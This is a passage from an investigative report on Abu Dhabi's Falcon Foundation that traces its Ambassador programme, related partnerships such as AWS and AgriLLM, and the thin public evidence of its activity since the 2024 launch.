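GFCC gives the most specific account of the Foundation's work in the article for which it interviewed Hacid. GFCC published the article on 7 April 2024, less than eight weeks after the launch, and wrote in the present tense that the Foundation "operates under two models of engagement". In the first, the Foundation recruits professors and researchers around the world as Falcon Ambassadors and gives them compute and money for research that uses Falcon. In the second, a consortium track, members work together on a particular problem and the Foundation supplies equipment and funds.

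GFCC gave one example of a project, in which universities in the United States, Canada and China were developing technology that would use Falcon to support DNA sequencing and predict future health risks. The article does not name the universities or any ambassador or consortium member, and no paper or result from the project has turned up since. Universities like to announce outside funding and researchers need to publish, so a collaboration across three countries should have left some public record in more than two and a half years. The project may have continued without Falcon, or it may never have got past planning, since GFCC described it only as "under development".

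The only public membership figure comes from TII's entry for the Stevie Awards, a business awards programme. TII wrote that seven companies from four countries had signed a letter of intent to join the Foundation, but did not name them. A letter of intent usually records a plan without binding anyone to it. The entry cites downloads from the first eight weeks of Falcon 2, which came out on 13 May 2024, so TII must have written it in July 2024 or later, when the Foundation was already about five months old.

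### The Ambassador programme

The Ambassadors are the only part of the plan with a public page. According to TII's *The Falcon Ambassador's Program*, university researchers and AI practitioners can propose three- to nine-month projects to improve the Falcon models. TII's team evaluates and shortlists the proposals, and the best ones receive compute. The page quotes Aaraj as TII's chief executive and Hacid as acting chief researcher. Both held those titles only between May and September 2024, so the text probably dates from that summer.

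The page describes the programme as "A TII initiative to fund researchers" and does not mention the Foundation, although GFCC had attributed the programme to the Foundation a few months earlier. The page lists no winners, budget or deadline.

Who makes the offer may not matter to a researcher who needs processors. It matters more for the promise of shared decisions, because TII chooses among outsiders' proposals in this programme. The support is also narrower than GFCC suggested, since the page lists only compute, which a professor cannot use to pay a research assistant.

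It is also unclear whether the Foundation added much with the new programme. TII had already offered compute for good proposals in 2023, with its own scientists as judges. The new programme put more emphasis on academics, who were asked to champion open source, but it still offered compute for good proposals.

AI71 made similar offers. TII's *Call for Proposal*, a page on the institute's Falcon site, invited developers to compete for compute with ideas for Falcon 2, though the text is written on behalf of AI71. In its $50,000 call, which ran through VentureOne's application portal, AI71 asked applicants to estimate the financial impact of their idea. AI71 described the sum as "combined". If that means the total for all winners, the prize was one six-thousandth of the Foundation's US$300 million.

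Middle East AI News' *AI71 call for 'Future of AI' proposals* pointed out at the time that ATRC had created the Foundation to support developers in the way the Linux Foundation does, but that AI71 and TII were both running the programmes that provided this support.

### Agreements with governments and companies

Abu Dhabi has continued to promote Falcon abroad and to find partners for it, mostly without using the Foundation's name.

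| Activity | Date | In whose name | Link to the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with Serbia, São Paulo and Uzbekistan | February 2024 | ATRC | Governments to encourage organisations to join |
| Ambassador programme | 2024 | TII | GFCC attributes it to the Foundation, TII's page does not |
| Calls for proposals | 2024 onwards | AI71 | None found |
| AgriLLM | 2024 onwards | UAE Presidential Court, with AI71 | None found |
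| Amazon collaboration | May 2025 | TII and AI71 | None found |

The three memoranda have the clearest link to the Foundation. ATRC announced that, under the Serbian memorandum, both sides would encourage Serbian organisations to join the Foundation and contribute to the Falcon models. According to ATRC's *São Paulo State signs landmark collaboration* (2024), the state committed to "urge" local organisations to do the same. ATRC's *Uzbekistan partners UAE’s Advanced Technology Research Council* (2024) describes a similar clause.

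ATRC evidently saw the Foundation as open to outside members and was asking friendly governments to help recruit them. But the Foundation was not a party to any of the three agreements, which all date from the week of its launch. Some of TII's seven companies may have come from Serbia, Brazil or Uzbekistan, but no member from those countries is known.

Serbia has since started work on its own language model. Mihailo Jovanović, who signed the Falcon memorandum as a minister, now heads the government's Office for IT and eGovernment. On 29 April 2026, he signed a protocol with 11 institutions to develop a national model for the Serbian language. UNDP's *Cooperation Protocol on the Development of a National Large Language Model* (2026) lists libraries, broadcasters, a news agency and language-technology groups among the signatories. Serbia could still build this model on Falcon, but the project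 gives its institutions another, domestic way to contribute to open AI.

TII and AI71 found their most important commercial partner, Amazon's cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), without the Foundation. In May 2025, the three agreed to make Falcon easier to buy and use. According to Amazon (2025), TII already offered several Falcon models through one AWS service and would add the latest ones to another, where customers pay for what they use and need little computing equipment of their own. AI71 would sell its products through AWS and develop new ones with it, while TII and AWS would work together on cryptography. Amazon's announcement does not mention the Foundation.

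When the Foundation launched, Middle East AI News argued that it would need the backing of big technology sellers. The AWS deal supplied some of that backing, which left the Foundation with less to do. But the deal did not replace the promised "open computing resources", because AWS charges for access and a grant would not.

AgriLLM, an AI project for agriculture, is closer to what TII said the Foundation was for. It adapts open models to a single sector, and its partners plan to publish the models, training data, a benchmark and a collection of farming documents. According to CGIAR, an international agricultural research organisation, the UAE Presidential Court's International Affairs Office set up AgriLLM, AI71 is the technology partner, and more than 15 organisations co-lead the project, including the Gates Foundation and the World Bank.

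AgriLLM's connection with Falcon is weaker than the publicity suggests. AI71 built the model it released in 2025 on Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In November 2024, The National's *UAE and Bill Gates unveil AI-powered agriculture solutions* (2024) had described AgriLLM as a project to fine-tune Falcon, and in 2026 Fast Company ME still credited Falcon with supporting it.

ATRC created AI71 to sell Falcon products, but AI71 chose a competitor's model for this release after testing Falcon too. It tested several models on 800 farming questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers. With access to reference documents, the fine-tuned Qwen3 scored 0.565 for correctness, and a fine-tuned Falcon 3 with a third of the parameters scored 0.545. Because the scores were close and AI71 plans to release a set of models, a Falcon version may follow.

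The Falcon Foundation is not among the twelve organisations AI71 thanks on the model's page. According to the page, AI71 fine-tuned the model in about 38 hours on eight Nvidia processors. Collecting and checking the 200,000 training examples must have taken much more work, but a foundation with even a small part of US$300 million could have paid for many such projects by now.

### Later mentions of the Foundation

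Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond* makes the Foundation look like a recent initiative, describing Abu Dhabi's strategy as having "taken a further step forward with the launch of the Falcon Foundation". The article is undated, but it links to a story about a deal at the November 2025 Dubai Airshow, so it probably appeared around the turn of 2026, nearly two years after the Foundation's launch.

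The writer reused Al Bannai's statement from TII's launch announcement and described the February 2024 plans in the present tense ("brings together developers, academia, industry and policymakers"), but didn't name any developer or university that the Foundation had brought together.

Public relations material has also continued to publicize the Foundation. MEPRA's *Flying the Falcon LLM in Abu Dhabi’s Mission to Democratize Access*, an entry in a Middle Eastern public relations award, describes TII's publicity campaign for Falcon and lists "the announcement of the $300 million Falcon Foundation" among its key achievements. That is a fair claim for an award that judges publicity, but it is not evidence of whether the Foundation later gave anyone money.

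All the articles based on the launch press release count as one source, and that release described intentions. A later article would be new evidence if it reported something that was not in the launch material, such as a grant, a meeting or a new member. The GFCC article and the Stevie entry, both from 2024, only just meet that standard.

Searches of the 2026 press in English and Arabic turn up nothing newer than the recycled descriptions. The only Arabic report found that names the Foundation is Al Khaleej's coverage of the launch, from 14 February 2024. Wamda, which covers start-ups in the region, has a page for its stories about the Foundation. In September 2026 that page still held only one story, about the launch. Web searches can miss reports, especially in closed archives, so they could have missed a small grant or a private meeting.

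In October 2026, Al Bayan reported on Falcon-Emirati and two companion models, one that turns speech into text and one that reads Arabic documents. TII officials Al Bannai, Aaraj and Hacid all commented, but none of them mentioned the Foundation in the remarks Al Bayan printed.

Hacid's comments the following month are more telling because their subject was so close to the Foundation's purpose. He told the state news agency WAM, in remarks that Al Bayan carried, that publishing models, benchmarks and research builds trust, attracts talent and lets others build on the results. He called partnerships with universities and companies essential, citing TII's joint robotics and AI laboratory with Nvidia, and said that sharing knowledge should include helping researchers to lead their own work in the long run. The report does not mention the Foundation, which Hacid himself had explained to GFCC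 in 2024. Agency reports leave a lot out, so he may have mentioned it, but it clearly was not central to what he said.

### What comparable organisations publish

The Foundation's silence is notable because many organisations of this kind publish a lot. The AI Alliance, a consortium for open-source AI led by Meta and IBM, began in December 2023, two months before the Foundation. DeepLearning.AI's *Champion for Openness* reported 57 founding members, including companies such as AMD, Intel, Sony and Hugging Face, and nonprofits such as the Linux Foundation.

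New members have their own reasons to announce that they have joined. In September 2024, *USP joins a collaborative network to develop artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that the University of São Paulo was the first Latin American institution in the AI Alliance, which by then had more than 100 members. Seven months earlier, the state of São Paulo had promised to urge local organisations to join the Falcon Foundation. The university's announcement shows that a prominent institution in the state wanted to belong to a body of this kind and was happy to say so. It does not show that the university rejected the Foundation, since it could have joined both.

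A list of members does not prove useful work. Meta and IBM also had far more existing partners to draw on than TII did, so a comparison within Abu Dhabi is perhaps fairer. Richard Morton of the Institute of Foundation Models told Fast Company ME that the institute's first K2 Think hackathon, a competition to build with its model, attracted more than 3,000 applicants and around 900 applications from over 50 countries. These figures come from the organiser, but the event did take place. The Foundation's only equivalent figure is the seven letters of intent.

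The Foundation could list the ambassadors, their project titles and the amount of compute each received on one web page. The list would also help it recruit, because researchers deciding whether to apply would want to know what kinds of proposal had succeeded.

### Three possible explanations

The Foundation may be active without publicity. GFCC describes it as a working organisation, the letters of intent also suggest activity, and companies sometimes keep research partnerships confidential. But secrecy doesn't fit the Foundation's purpose, which was to build a worldwide community, with ambassadors speaking publicly for open-source AI. TII also promotes Falcon openly and has entered it for at least two awards. It is hard to see why it would hide successful grants from the developers it was trying to attract.

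TII may instead have absorbed the Foundation's work. The best evidence is the Ambassador programme, which GFCC attributed to the Foundation and TII then ran as its own. The Stevie entry refers to "TII's own Falcon Foundation", an odd way to describe an independent nonprofit with several founding members. At the launch, Middle East AI News wrote that TII would drive the Foundation "initially", and TII may have kept doing so. Absorption would better explain the disappearance of the Foundation's name than the lack of results, because TII has not published the names of any ambassadors either.

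Another possibility is that TII never finished setting up the Foundation. It has no public charter or publicly named officers, and in mid-2024 companies still only intended to join. Johnson, who had presented the Foundation with Al Bannai, left TII in May of that year. Interest in new Falcon models may also have been fading. The Stevie entry gives 85,000 downloads for Falcon 2 in its first eight weeks, against more than 45 million for all Falcon models since 2023, and a smaller following would have made a large membership body harder to justify. However, the same entry lists "the establishment of the Falcon Foundation" among TII's achievements, and the Foundation may have been registered without publicity.

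The most likely explanation combines parts of the last two. TII seems to have planned a membership organisation, offered the research grants itself, and never recruited enough members to have anything to announce. This is an inference from limited evidence, and a list of ambassadors or financial accounts could overturn it.
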